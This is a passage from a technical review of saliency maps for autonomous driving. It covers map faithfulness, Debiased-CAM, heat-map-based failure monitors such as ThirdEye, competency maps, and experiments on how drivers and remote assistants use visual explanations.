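| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad changed none of these scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the mapping method. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because this detector has no ReLUs, so the method's special rule never applies and it computes an ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the scrambled network produced a checkerboard pattern. Padmanabhan and colleagues call this a failure in one place but count all the methods as passing in another, so the checklist evidently leaves room for judgement. The scores come from only 15 images, which is too few to guide a carmaker's choice of detector, but they do give it a reason to test its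 own.

In his talk *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) cites Adebayo and colleagues as saying that saliency maps are "not always faithful", but in his closing table he simply rates them as not faithful. Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 results support only the milder wording, because plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed their tests.

### Blur, colour shifts and darkness

Glare, rain and darkness can cause a driving network to fail, and they can also distort the map meant to explain the failure. The closest evidence comes from *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022), which compared Grad-CAM maps for increasingly degraded images with the map for the clean image. None of the networks controlled a car. Their tasks included naming objects, recognising activities in photographs from wearable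 cameras, and describing outdoor scenes.

The maps drifted further from the originals as the blur increased. In one photograph of a man with a fish, the map for the label "fish" moved from the fish to the man. Colour shifts had less effect than blur, and a shift towards orange had more effect than one towards blue. The maps also drifted when the researchers gradually turned daytime scenes into night. In pilot tests, snow, fog and frost had a moderate effect, while changes in brightness or contrast had very little.

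Training on degraded images didn't reliably solve the problem. With colour shifts, a retrained network was about as accurate as the original, but its maps were further from the clean ones, which engineers would have missed if they had checked only accuracy.

The proposed correction, Debiased-CAM, makes the map part of the training. An ordinary network first produces maps for clean images. A second network then receives degraded versions of the same images, and training minimises three errors together:

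L = L_y + ω_M × L_M + ω_b × L_b

L_y is the error in the network's main task, such as naming the object. L_M is the mean squared difference between the second network's Grad-CAM map and the clean-image map. L_b is the error in estimating how badly the image is degraded, a task that lets one network handle many levels of degradation. The weights ω_M and ω_b set the importance of L_M and L_b. The first network supplies the correct regions, so nobody has to mark them by hand.

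On the wearable-camera photographs, ordinary retraining on blurred images raised the maps' similarity to the clean ones by less than 44%. Debiased-CAM raised it by up to 229%, and the network also recognised the activities better.

### What people made of the corrected maps

Zhang and colleagues tested the maps with online workers, using a hypothetical smart camera that blurs its images for privacy. In the first study, 32 participants marked the important parts of ten clear photographs on a grid, then saw a blurred version with three maps: the clean-image map, the ordinary map of the blurred image and the corrected map. The ordinary map matched their markings 21% to 44% as well as the clean-image map did, and the corrected map 69% to 79% as well. Participants also rated how well each map represented the label. The clean-image map averaged 7.8 out of 10, the corrected map 6.0 to 7.2 and the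 ordinary map 3.1 to 5.0, depending on the blur.

The second study resembles an operator's task more closely. Its analysis covers 155 participants, who saw a blurred image, the machine's label and one map, then judged what the image showed.

| Result | Ordinary map | Corrected map |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, weak blur | 18.2% | 9.5% |
| Confidence in the true label, weak blur | 75.4% | 82.8% |
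| Helpfulness, weak blur (−3 to +3) | 0.15 | 1.56 |
| Helpfulness, strong blur (−3 to +3) | −0.49 | 0.60 |

The error rates have margins of about three percentage points each, so the true reduction in errors could be well under half. On clear images, participants were right 99% of the time whichever map they saw. Under strong blur they were right about 80% of the time, and the corrected map didn't improve their answers, although they still rated it as more helpful. An operator's preference for a display is therefore poor evidence that it helps. One participant praised a misleading map for making a blurry picture clearer, then saw the original image and realised that the map was "in the wrong spot".

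For a disengagement, the larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues measure faithfulness by a map's similarity to the clean-image map, not by how well it reflects the network. They acknowledge that the distorted maps "truly reflect the model reasoning" of the ordinary network. If low sun at the roadworks shifts the driving network's response from the cones to a bright patch of asphalt, and the safety driver has to brake, a map that highlights the asphalt looks faulty but may be the best available clue to what went wrong.

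Debiased-CAM retrains the network as well as the map, and the better accuracy suggests that the network uses more of the right evidence. But the training error also falls whenever the map looks right, even if glare still affects the output in ways that Grad-CAM misses. Masking the glare and the cones separately in the retrained network could distinguish these cases, but measuring similarity to a clean map can't. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could use such training to make an unfair model's explanation look fair.

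A remote assistant who needs to find the cones in a murky image might be better off with the corrected map, while an engineer investigating the failure would need the map from the network that was driving. (A sudden change in the map could also serve as an alarm, which researchers have tested in simulators.)

### Small changes, large differences

A map can change abruptly while the driving decision stays almost the same. If the dark pixels have a brightness of 10 and the bright ones 176, the toy steering network produces an angle of 3 × 166 × 0.01 = 4.98 degrees, just under its limit of 5, and the gradient map shows the cone's edge. If the bright pixels rise by one level to 177, the angle reaches the limit and the gradient drops to zero. The car steers only 0.02 degrees further, but the cone disappears from the map.

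Integrated gradients avoids that jump but can change in other ways. Suppose the camera's exposure makes every pixel 50 levels brighter than in the original example. The filter's weights add up to zero, so the steering angle remains 5.7 degrees. With a black baseline, however, each dark pixel's contribution goes from −0.1 to −0.6 degrees and each bright pixel's from 2 to 2.5. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a similar test, based on the principle that any change in the explanation is unwanted when the model's behaviour stays the same by design.

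In the best-known demonstration, Ghorbani and colleagues (2017) searched for changes to ordinary photographs that were too faint to see but would move the map without changing the predicted label. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes how the highlighting for a monarch butterfly moved from its wings to the leaves behind it. The attack worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Because the researchers looked for these changes deliberately, the result doesn't show how often sunlight or camera noise would move the map in a car.

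On a live display, an unstable map would flicker. Du and colleagues noticed that the features highlighted in their steering network for short video sequences changed from frame to frame, and took this as a sign that the network used the differences between frames. That is possible, since the network was designed to process sequences, but an unstable gradient would produce the same flicker, and they didn't test which explanation was right. One test would be to run the network many times on a single sequence, adding new faint noise each time. If the map changes about as much as it did between frames while the steering stays steady, motion is not needed to explain the flicker.

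Averaging the maps over time would steady the display but delay it. An average over ten frames at 30 frames per second covers a third of a second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels about 12 metres. Averaging could also hide a real change, such as the network switching from the left-hand lane line to the right-hand one.

Different methods can also disagree about a single image. In an example from *qZACH-ViT*, gradient and masking methods highlighted a narrow region at the bottom of a medical scan, while Grad-CAM and the network's built-in map were more diffuse for the same prediction. Two maps can differ and both be correct if they measure different things, as the plain gradient and integrated gradients did at the cone's edge in the toy network.

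Showing an operator both maps would only give them more to interpret during a handover. Agreement between the maps wouldn't show that either one explains the network's behavior, because guided backpropagation often agrees with an edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

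## Simulation tests of heat maps as failure warnings

A heat map can be used to trigger a disengagement as well as to illustrate one. Software can reduce each map to a number, compare it with the values typical of normal driving, and issue a takeover request when the number is unusually high. The driver doesn't need to see the map. Because the software runs continuously, it could also catch some silent failures.

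### How ThirdEye turns a map into an alarm

Stocco and colleagues built ThirdEye to work this way. In normal driving, the map of their steering network was bright along the two edges of the lane. A few seconds before the car left the road, much of the brightness had spread to the background. ThirdEye tries to detect such changes in four steps:

1. Compute a SmoothGrad map of the steering angle for each camera frame, averaged over 20 noisy copies.
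2. Reduce the map to a single score.
3. Take the highest score in each one-second window. (Averaging the scores in the window worked less well.)
4. Sound the alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

The team tried three scores. In these formulas, hₜ(p) is the value of pixel p in the map at time t, and N is the number of values in the map:

- average: (1/N) Σₚ hₜ(p)
- change over time: (1/N) Σₚ [hₜ(p) − hₜ₋₁(p)]
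- reconstruction error: (1/N) Σₚ [hₜ(p) − ĥₜ(p)]²

The last score uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. ThirdEye's autoencoder is trained on maps of normal driving and compresses each one to two numbers. It reconstructs familiar maps fairly well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the map h and its reconstruction ĥ suggests something is wrong.

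Suppose a map has four pixels with values of 8, 0, 0 and 0, and in the next frame they are 0, 0, 0 and 8. The bright spot has moved, but the average is still 2. The average change between frames is zero because the −8 and the +8 cancel, whereas ignoring the signs would give 4. The published formula keeps the signs, but the software may well ignore them, since the team fitted the scores with a distribution that allows only positive values. The reconstruction error would rise if bright spots in the new place were rare in the autoencoder's training data.

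Stocco and colleagues expected maps to become dimmer and more scattered when the car drove badly, which would lower the average score, yet the alarm sounds when the score is high. Either the maps became brighter instead, or the software reverses the score in a step that the paper doesn't describe.

ThirdEye sets its alarm threshold without needing examples of failures. It fits a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for positive numbers, to the scores from normal driving and places the threshold at the 95th percentile. About 5% of windows of normal driving should therefore set off an alarm.

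### The first results

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in the Udacity driving simulator, on a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. The steering network, NVIDIA's DAVE-2, had learned to drive in sunshine. They recorded 71 laps in which something was wrong:

- 21 laps had severe weather or lighting, such as snow at night.
- 30 laps had rain, fog or snow at ten intensities each, without the change in lighting.
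- 20 laps took place in sunshine but with deliberately flawed networks, for example ones trained on wrongly labelled images.

The car left the road 349 times, and the flawed networks caused about two-thirds of these failures. The scores for normal driving came from three more laps, driven in sunshine with the unflawed network.

With the change-over-time score, ThirdEye caught an average of 100% of the failures one second ahead, 99% two seconds ahead and 98% three seconds ahead across the three groups of laps. It was compared with SelfOracle, which some of the same researchers had introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). SelfOracle also uses an autoencoder, but it reconstructs the camera image and uses no information from the driving network. It caught 96%, 87% and 75% of the failures at the same three intervals.

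The gap was widest for the flawed networks, where the camera image looks normal until the car is in trouble. In one lap, a flawed network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score spiked a few seconds earlier, while SelfOracle's rose above its threshold only once the car was on the grass and the view had changed.

The design of the test makes it hard to tell whether ThirdEye anticipated failures or merely recognised bad conditions. A monitor that sounded the alarm throughout every snowy lap would catch every failure in the snow, and if false alarms are counted only in sunny laps, as the paper states in one place, its constant warnings would not count against it. ThirdEye's results hardly worsened when the warning time rose from one second to three, which fits the possibility that it was recognising bad conditions. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the flawed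 networks were also highly uncertain all the time. A driver would learn from such an alarm that the network is unreliable today, but not whether the next bend is dangerous.

### A re-test against measures of uncertainty

Two members of the team and a third researcher repeated the comparison in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024). They corrected a timing flaw in the original test, which had treated every 15 frames as one second although the recordings came from computers running at different frame rates. The new test covered 265 failures and added two monitors that measure steering uncertainty directly.

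A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the network, each trained from a different random starting point. If five copies steer 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2 degrees to the right, the variance is small. If they steer −10, 4, 15, 0 and 8 degrees, the variance is large and the monitor sounds the alarm. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network by running it many times with randomly chosen units switched off.

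| Test | Monitor | Caught 1 s ahead | Caught 3 s ahead | Precision 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ThirdEye | 100% | 98% | 44% |
| Original | SelfOracle | 96% | 75% | 27% |
| Re-test | ThirdEye | 93% | 82% | 24% |
| Re-test | SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 53% |
| Re-test | Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 83% | 34% |
| Re-test | Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 84% | 71% |
| Re-test | Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 84% | 89% |

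Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. SelfOracle's precision improved partly because the re-test used a stricter threshold, the 99th percentile instead of the 95th.

Three seconds ahead, ThirdEye caught almost as many failures as the ensembles, but about three of every four of its alarms were false, compared with fewer than one in three for the ensemble of five. ThirdEye caught far more of the failures caused by flawed networks than SelfOracle did (95% against 57%, averaged over the three warning times), but the ensemble of five caught 92% of them with no false alarms.

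ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles, though Grewal and colleagues don't specify which ensemble. If it was the ensemble of five, which took 2.5 milliseconds per image, ThirdEye needed about 0.26 seconds per image. At 15 frames per second, it could then process only about one frame in four.

The ensembles can't show an engineer what was wrong with the flawed network that was driving. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for them and ran these on the existing recordings, so the ensembles' disagreement indicates only that a scene is difficult. ThirdEye's maps, by contrast, come from the network that was driving. *XMutant* (2025) later used ThirdEye's change-over-time score in system-level testing, where slow computation and false alarms matter less than they do to a driver.

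### Learning to predict the steering error

ThirdEye learns only what normal maps look like. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) instead used camera data to train a second network on examples of a driving network's mistakes. They recorded how far the driving network's decisions differed from a human driver's and trained the second network to estimate the difference, so that a car could alert its driver early.

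Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used heat maps instead of camera images to predict failures. They trained PilotNet on 54,000 frames and computed VisualBackProp maps from a deliberately undertrained version, because a very accurate network would have made too few mistakes to learn from. They then trained a second network of the same design to predict the steering error from the map alone, and counted an error of more than five degrees as a failure.

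| Steering wheel angle | Failures caught from maps | Failures caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on gentle curves, which make up most motorway driving, but even there the predictor missed more than half of the failures. Mohseni and colleagues call the results preliminary and give no false-alarm rate. The advantage on gentle curves is therefore difficult to judge, since a predictor that raises the alarm more often will catch more failures whatever its input.

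Some of the errors also occurred because PilotNet received no route, so its input at a junction didn't indicate whether the human driver was about to turn. A predictor can learn that heat maps of junctions accompany large errors, and its warning would be useful, but the map would not show that the missing route caused the error.

VisualBackProp maps can help predict errors because certain patterns in the maps tend to accompany them, but the maps can't show why the network steered as it did. Similarly, ThirdEye's success doesn't prove that its maps are faithful. Snow would also change the output of an edge detector, and an alarm based on that change might catch many failures. Stocco and colleagues didn't compute ThirdEye's three scores on edge-detector images, a control that would have shown how much the driving network contributes.

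### Newer monitors without heat maps

Recent work on failure warnings mostly doesn't use heat maps. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attached a small monitor to three modern driving networks in the CARLA simulator. It takes the networks' internal representations of nearby road users, the car's own plan and the road layout, and gives each item a risk score. The target events were collisions, ignored red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. With false alarms in at most 5% of the frames, the monitor caught 50%, 73% and 71% of the events on the three networks. These figures are lower than ThirdEye's, but the two can't be compared directly because the task was city driving with other traffic rather than keeping to an empty track. The team also chose the alarm thresholds using the test routes. When they fixed the threshold in advance, a simpler monitor that tracks fluctuations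 in the planned path caught 60% of the events on one of the networks, while their own caught 44%.

One argument for heat maps is that they show activity inside the network, where trouble might be visible before it affects the steering. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested the general idea on a planning network called VAD, using its internal features instead of heat maps. They trained one monitor on those features and another on information available outside the network: the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. They counted a plan as a failure if it deviated from the recorded path by more than two metres on average.

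Each monitor was scored by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The internal monitor reached 0.868 and the external one 0.924. Combining them did not clearly improve the result. The external monitor had an unfair advantage because failure was defined by the planned path, but the combination also showed no clear gain when Advani and colleagues switched to outcomes such as coming too close to other road users. A heat map might contain information that these features lack. Anyone proposing one as an alarm would now have to show that it improves on the car's speed and planned path, a comparison that neither ThirdEye nor Mohseni and colleagues made.

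### Is three seconds enough?

In three seconds, a car covers about 40 metres at the simulator's 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) and 108 metres at 130 km/h. Stocco and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour. They also cite research on seat belts that tighten before a crash, for which half a second to three seconds is adequate. The seat belt range doesn't account for the time a human operator needs to look up, understand the scene and choose a lane.

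Drivers in takeover experiments often get more time. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers from a motorway simulator study with 57 drivers. The drivers were playing a memory game before the takeover request, which came seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash scene ahead. That is more than twice ThirdEye's longest tested warning. The drivers had to change lanes to avoid the crash scene.

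The study defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal movement, so it does not include the lane change that follows. If a driver took two seconds to make this movement, a three-second warning would leave one second, or 13 metres at 30 miles per hour, for the lane change.

Takeover times were also hard to predict. A statistical model based on each driver's age, experience and driving style was off by 1.0 second on average. Adding questionnaire answers and eye movements only reduced the error to 0.88 seconds. Drivers who felt less able to handle the task generally took longer. A warning just long enough for a typical driver would therefore leave many others with too little time.

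Longer warnings may be possible when conditions worsen slowly. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports signs of trouble in the camera images up to six seconds ahead, but notes that the simulated weather was designed to worsen gradually. A monitor would have the same advantage in thickening fog, but not with roadworks hidden behind a bend. In the more varied traffic of the *SRP* tests, the average warning was 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, with missed events counted as zero. Dividing by the share of events caught gives about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds for events that triggered an alarm. The test counted only alarms in the last two seconds, so earlier warnings could not raise the average.

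### False alarms per hour

ThirdEye makes a decision every second, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce 180 false alarms an hour (5% of 3,600 one-second windows). A driver would get one every 20 seconds on average, in good weather, with a network that was driving well. Some of these alarms would fall in neighbouring windows and merge into longer ones, so the driver could be interrupted less often.

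Grewal and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, which would have these effects:

| Threshold (percentile of normal driving) | Expected false alarms per hour |
|---|---|
| 95th | 180 |
| 99th | 36 |
| 99.9th | 3.6 |
| 99.99th | 0.36 |
| 99.999th | 0.036, or one every 28 hours |

ThirdEye did best at the 95th percentile on a combined score that weights caught failures much more heavily than false alarms. The ensembles did best at the 99.9th percentile and worked well at all five. But the expected alarm rates come from the fitted curve, and a few sunny laps are far too little driving to check whether an alarm occurs only once in 28 hours.

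Precision would also be much lower on the road than in these tests, because failures are rarer. Suppose a car drove badly enough to fail once an hour. ThirdEye's original settings would give the driver 180 false alarms an hour and catch 98% of failures, so about one alarm in 185 would be correct. The ensemble of five would average roughly 3.6 false alarms an hour and catch 94% of failures, so about one alarm in five would be correct. If the car failed only once in 1,000 hours, even the ensemble would give several thousand false alarms for each correct one.

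The newer *EvoEye* (2026), which predicts collisions for the Apollo driving system, also reports results at a 5% false-alarm rate, counted per frame. Over an hour, 5% of frames amounts to three minutes of false warnings. The per-frame rate doesn't show whether those minutes are one long alarm or hundreds of short ones, which a driver would experience very differently.

### Mapping what lowers the network's competency

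Suppose ThirdEye sounded the alarm at the roadworks and the car showed the driver the latest heat map. The map would explain the steering angle, but the alarm would have come from a different number, such as the change between two maps. A picture of that change would better explain the alarm, but the driver would have to interpret the difference between two heat maps.

Tracing ThirdEye's average score back to the pixels is even harder. The score is an average of gradients, so its gradient involves second derivatives of the steering angle. In a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, the first derivatives change only when a ReLU switches on or off, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the map would be blank.

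A better starting point is a score that directly expresses how far the network can be trusted. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, worked at Berkeley on such a score for image classifiers. They define competency as the probability that the classifier's answer is correct, and estimate a lower limit for it:

C(X) ≥ P(correct | X, familiar) × P(familiar | X)

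Here X is the image, and "familiar" means that it resembles the training images. If a classifier is 95% sure of its answer assuming the image is familiar, but the probability that the image is familiar is only 20%, the competency score is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Multiplying the two prevents a network from appearing trustworthy just because it is confident about an unfamiliar image.

A map based on this score comes closer to answering the driver's question, "Why did it give up?" At the roadworks, a steering map might highlight the yellow lines the car was following, while a competency map might highlight an unusual machine behind the cones that made the scene unfamiliar, even if the machine didn't affect the steering. As with an uncertainty value, the map explains the handover only if the score triggered it. Something harmless, such as an odd advertisement, can also lower the score.

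Pohland and Tomlin compared five ways of computing the map. Three crop the image, hide parts of it or alter parts of it, and then recalculate the competency score. The other two were the most successful. The gradient method takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel and averages it over segments of the image. The reconstruction method hides one segment at a time and has an autoencoder fill the gap from the classifier's features. If the reconstruction is poor, the segment is probably unfamiliar.

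The maps were tested on simulated pictures of the moon containing astronauts and buildings that were not in the training images, on German speed limit signs with an unfamiliar 20 km/h limit, and on photographs from an unexplored part of a park. People had marked the unfamiliar pixels by hand. The table gives the share of pixels that each map classified correctly.

| Map | Moon | Speed limit signs | Park |
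|---|---|---|---|
| Competency gradients | 82% | 84% | 77% |
| Reconstruction | 96% | 92% | 76% |
| Grad-CAM | 66% | 70% | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 78% | 50% | 34% |
| LayerCAM | 74% | 88% | 31% |

The last three explain the predicted class. Their mostly poor results confirm that a map for one target score is a poor substitute for a map of another, but don't show that they explain the predicted class badly. The figures for the signs make the maps look better than they are, because the unfamiliar digit 2 covers few pixels and a map can miss it while being right about most of the image. Only 26% of the pixels that the reconstruction method marked as unfamiliar belonged to the digit.

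The reconstruction method also has a weakness as an explanation because it doesn't use the competency score. It finds unfamiliar regions whether or not they lowered the score. The gradient method does trace the score, though it is less accurate at finding unfamiliar regions on two of the three datasets. To find out which map is more faithful, researchers would have to change the highlighted regions and check whether the competency score recovers.

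Both methods usually took about a tenth of a second, although the gradient method needed 0.32 seconds for the signs, so speed would not rule out a display in a car. However, Pohland and Tomlin tested only classifiers, not driving networks, and had no drivers use the maps.

### A map of the alarm itself

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) combines an alarm with a map of its causes and tests the combination on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot. It retrains the robot's navigation network so that the network's compact internal description of an ordinary image stays close to a standard distribution. The alarm score u measures how far the current description is from that distribution. Grad-CAM then uses u as its target score, so the map shows which image regions raised u, regardless of what the robot was doing.

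Software divides the map into left, centre and right. If the trouble is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise it goes back the way it came.

Wang and colleagues compared this robot with one that had the same alarm but chose its escape moves at random. When an obstacle suddenly appeared close by, each robot detected it in 18 of 20 trials. The robot with the map recovered in 17 of those 18 cases, and the other in 11. In dead ends, using the map raised the rate of correct handling from 75% to 95%. The map made no difference when the researchers blacked out the camera image, since no region of a black image can be identified as the cause, and both robots correctly asked for help every time. In cluttered spots, false highlights sometimes led the robot back into the place it was trying to leave.

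This is better evidence that a map is useful than a high prediction score, because both conditions used the same alarm and only the map differed. But the robot takes only a direction from the map and follows a fixed rule. A driver at the roadworks has to recognise what is under the bright patch, decide whether it matters and check the next lane for the lorry, all within a few seconds of warning.

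## Controlled experiments with drivers and remote assistants

No one appears to have published a controlled experiment measuring whether seeing a heat map computed from a driving network, before or during a handover, helps operators. Mandalika and colleagues, for example, proposed Grad-CAM overlays for operators but didn't test them with any operators.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Drivers in a simulator could approach the roadworks while playing a game, and all receive the same takeover request. One group would see no map, a second would see the map computed from the network, and a third would see an equally bright map from a different scene. Any bright patch might make a driver look up sooner, so only a difference between the second and third groups would show that the map's content had helped.

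Until someone tests computed saliency maps on people acting as drivers, passengers or remote assistants, the evidence has to come from two kinds of study. Some showed people computed maps of still images, with nobody driving. Others put people in one of those roles but showed them boxes, coloured shapes, planned paths or text instead.

### Predicting a network's mistakes from its maps

A map would help an operator if it showed when the network was likely to be wrong. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with 64 people who had a technical background, using a network that labels the objects in photographs. Participants predicted whether the network would report a cat in seven new photographs and a horse in seven others. To learn how the network behaved, they studied 12 similar photographs for each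 prediction: six in which it had found the animal, three in which it had missed one, and three in which it had reported one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw heat maps of these examples, computed by layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a heat map of the photograph they had to make a prediction about.

Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. This was barely statistically significant (p = .045, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the maps had no effect). Over 14 photographs, the difference amounts to less than one extra correct answer. The maps didn't change how confident participants felt.

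Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they correctly predicted the result for 79.4% of the photographs in which the network found the animal, but for only 46.9% of those in which it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. Guessing at random would have given 50%. Participants expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are tentative because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks.

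The maps were not much help when the network missed an animal in the examples, an error that resembles a silent failure. They usually highlighted very little, so participants could see that the network had found hardly any evidence, but not why.

The maps did change what people paid attention to. When participants with maps were asked what the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the features they listed were things a map can mark, such as legs or an outline. The figure was 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. If low sun washes out the whole camera image at the roadworks, a map has no single region to mark. An engineer who relies on it might blame the cones and overlook the light.

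In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran a larger set of experiments with nearly 1,000 people, comparing four ways of explaining image classifiers, including Grad-CAM. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation but no class name, and tried to pick the correct one. They were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore contained some useful information, but not enough to rely on. Two of the four methods compare parts of the image with training examples, so the figures may not hold for Grad-CAM alone.

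An operator at a handover sees one decision and one explanation, with no alternatives to compare. Wrong predictions looked convincing to participants in that situation. Participants also liked having explanations, and would have switched to a model without them only if it was 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate. As with Debiased-CAM, people's liking for a display is weak evidence that it helps them.

### When computed maps help and when they hurt

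*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 experiments and interview studies in which people worked with computed saliency maps. Of these, 47 compared having the maps with having none. Among those 47 studies, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a single study can find a benefit in one condition and none in another. They do not measure the size of the effects.

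Müller found that the choice of mapping method mattered surprisingly little and that the task mattered more. The tasks in the review correspond roughly to those of different people involved with a self-driving car.

Maps helped most consistently when people looked for faults in a network, such as signs that it relied on an irrelevant part of the image. Professional developers said in interviews that maps help them form and test ideas about what a network is using. An engineer who investigates a disengagement from recordings does similar work. With the maps, however, some developers stopped searching once a few examples seemed to confirm their first idea.

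In these studies, maps consistently failed to help people understand why a network confuses two similar classes. In several, the maps looked almost the same for correct and incorrect predictions. The same might happen if a driving network mistook a worker for a cone.

A driver or remote assistant mostly has to judge the scene, and maps didn't usually help people judge images, whether they were doctors classifying medical images or sonar experts recognising mines. In one medical study, maps helped when the network was right, but also led experts to see disease in images that showed none. In another study, people with maps agreed with the network more often when its confidence was low and less often when it was high. An operator who responded this way would trust the car at the wrong times.

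In an experiment with experienced chess players, one type of map helped them choose their moves and two others made them play worse. When a map failed to highlight something important, players tended to miss it. Müller suggests that maps are useful when the main question is where something is. At the roadworks, the driver can already see where the cones are, and the difficulty is deciding what to do about them.

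Some studies also found that maps slowed people down or overloaded them. That may not matter to an engineer, but a driver taking over from the car has little time.

Saliency maps may also be useful for training remote assistants before any handover takes place. In two studies, people learned to tell very similar categories apart with saliency maps as feedback, and then did better in a later test. Remote assistants could perhaps study maps of recorded disengagements in the same way to learn which scenes tend to mislead the network. They could then use that knowledge during a real handover without having to read a map.

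The review's evidence is uneven. Müller set no minimum quality standard, and only 53% of the studies reported statistical tests of how well people performed. At least 62% used laypeople as participants. The review also excluded studies of video, so none of its results come from people watching a moving road scene.

### Coloured objects for remote assistants

In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) asked 114 people in an online experiment to imagine themselves as remote assistants. Each person watched seven simulated videos from a car's front camera, and each video ended with the car stopping itself. In one, a construction site and a parked lorry blocked the road while pedestrians crossed in front. In another, cyclists were hidden behind oncoming traffic.

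One group saw the plain video, another saw red and yellow boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, a third saw the vehicles and pedestrians themselves coloured red or yellow, and the last saw both the boxes and the colouring. The colouring shows which pixels belong to an object, although Brandt and colleagues call it "saliency mapping" and argue that it shows the exact pixels an algorithm used to identify the object. If a network recognised a pedestrian partly from the crossing beneath them and ignored most of their coat, the colouring would look the same.

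The researchers also made the videos and highlights in a game engine, so the highlights showed perfect detection. An assistant could never have learned from them that the car had missed someone.

After watching, participants answered questionnaires on a scale from 1 to 5. The complacency questionnaire covered their attitudes to monitoring the automation and to letting it reduce their workload.

| Display | Participants | Understanding and predictability | Trust | Complacency |
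|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain video | 25 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 2.82 |
| Colouring | 30 | 3.17 | 3.20 | 3.14 |
| Boxes | 29 | 3.18 | 3.14 | 2.75 |
| Both | 25 | 3.08 | 3.16 | 3.03 |

Understanding and trust hardly differed between the groups. Situation awareness, which participants rated on a separate questionnaire, didn't differ significantly in any of the seven scenarios.

The complacency result is too uncertain to count for or against colouring. Complacency did differ overall (p = .042), but the type of display accounted for only about 5% of the variation, and no pair of groups differed significantly after Brandt and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The direction of the difference is also unclear. Complacency is highest with colouring in the table, but in their discussion Brandt and colleagues describe it as lowest with colouring and higher in the two groups with boxes. Reading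 the scale backwards doesn't reconcile the two, because the group with both displays would then have been less complacent than the group with the plain video. The group sizes in the table also add up to 109, although the statistical tests fit a sample of 114.

The lack of a difference in awareness is easier to interpret, but it is weak evidence about working remote assistants. Participants didn't have to make decisions, such as choosing a route around the lorry or confirming that the car could continue, and they could see most of the objects clearly without highlighting. Brandt and colleagues point to another experiment, in which highlighting improved remote assistants' awareness in fog or rain. Highlighting probably helps most when objects are hard to see, though a detector also makes more mistakes in those conditions.

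### Missing boxes during silent failures

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues had 48 experienced drivers each face six silent failures on a loop of city streets in a simulator. Three hazards were in plain view, including a construction zone and a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car, were hidden at first. The car gave no alert, and the driver had to brake or steer in time.

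The simulator drew graphics over the view ahead, as a head-up display might. Twelve drivers saw boxes and labels on detected objects, twelve saw the car's planned path as a green line reaching three to five seconds ahead, twelve saw both, and twelve saw neither. The researchers had driven and recorded the routes themselves, then added the graphics, which were neither heat maps nor the output of a network. When a failure was due, they left out the box around the hazard, drew the planned path straight through the hazard, or did both.

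The displays therefore contained a clue to the failure, because a pedestrian without a box looks wrong when every other pedestrian has one. A computed heat map would give a weaker clue, because pedestrians who don't affect the steering should be dark on it even when nothing has failed.

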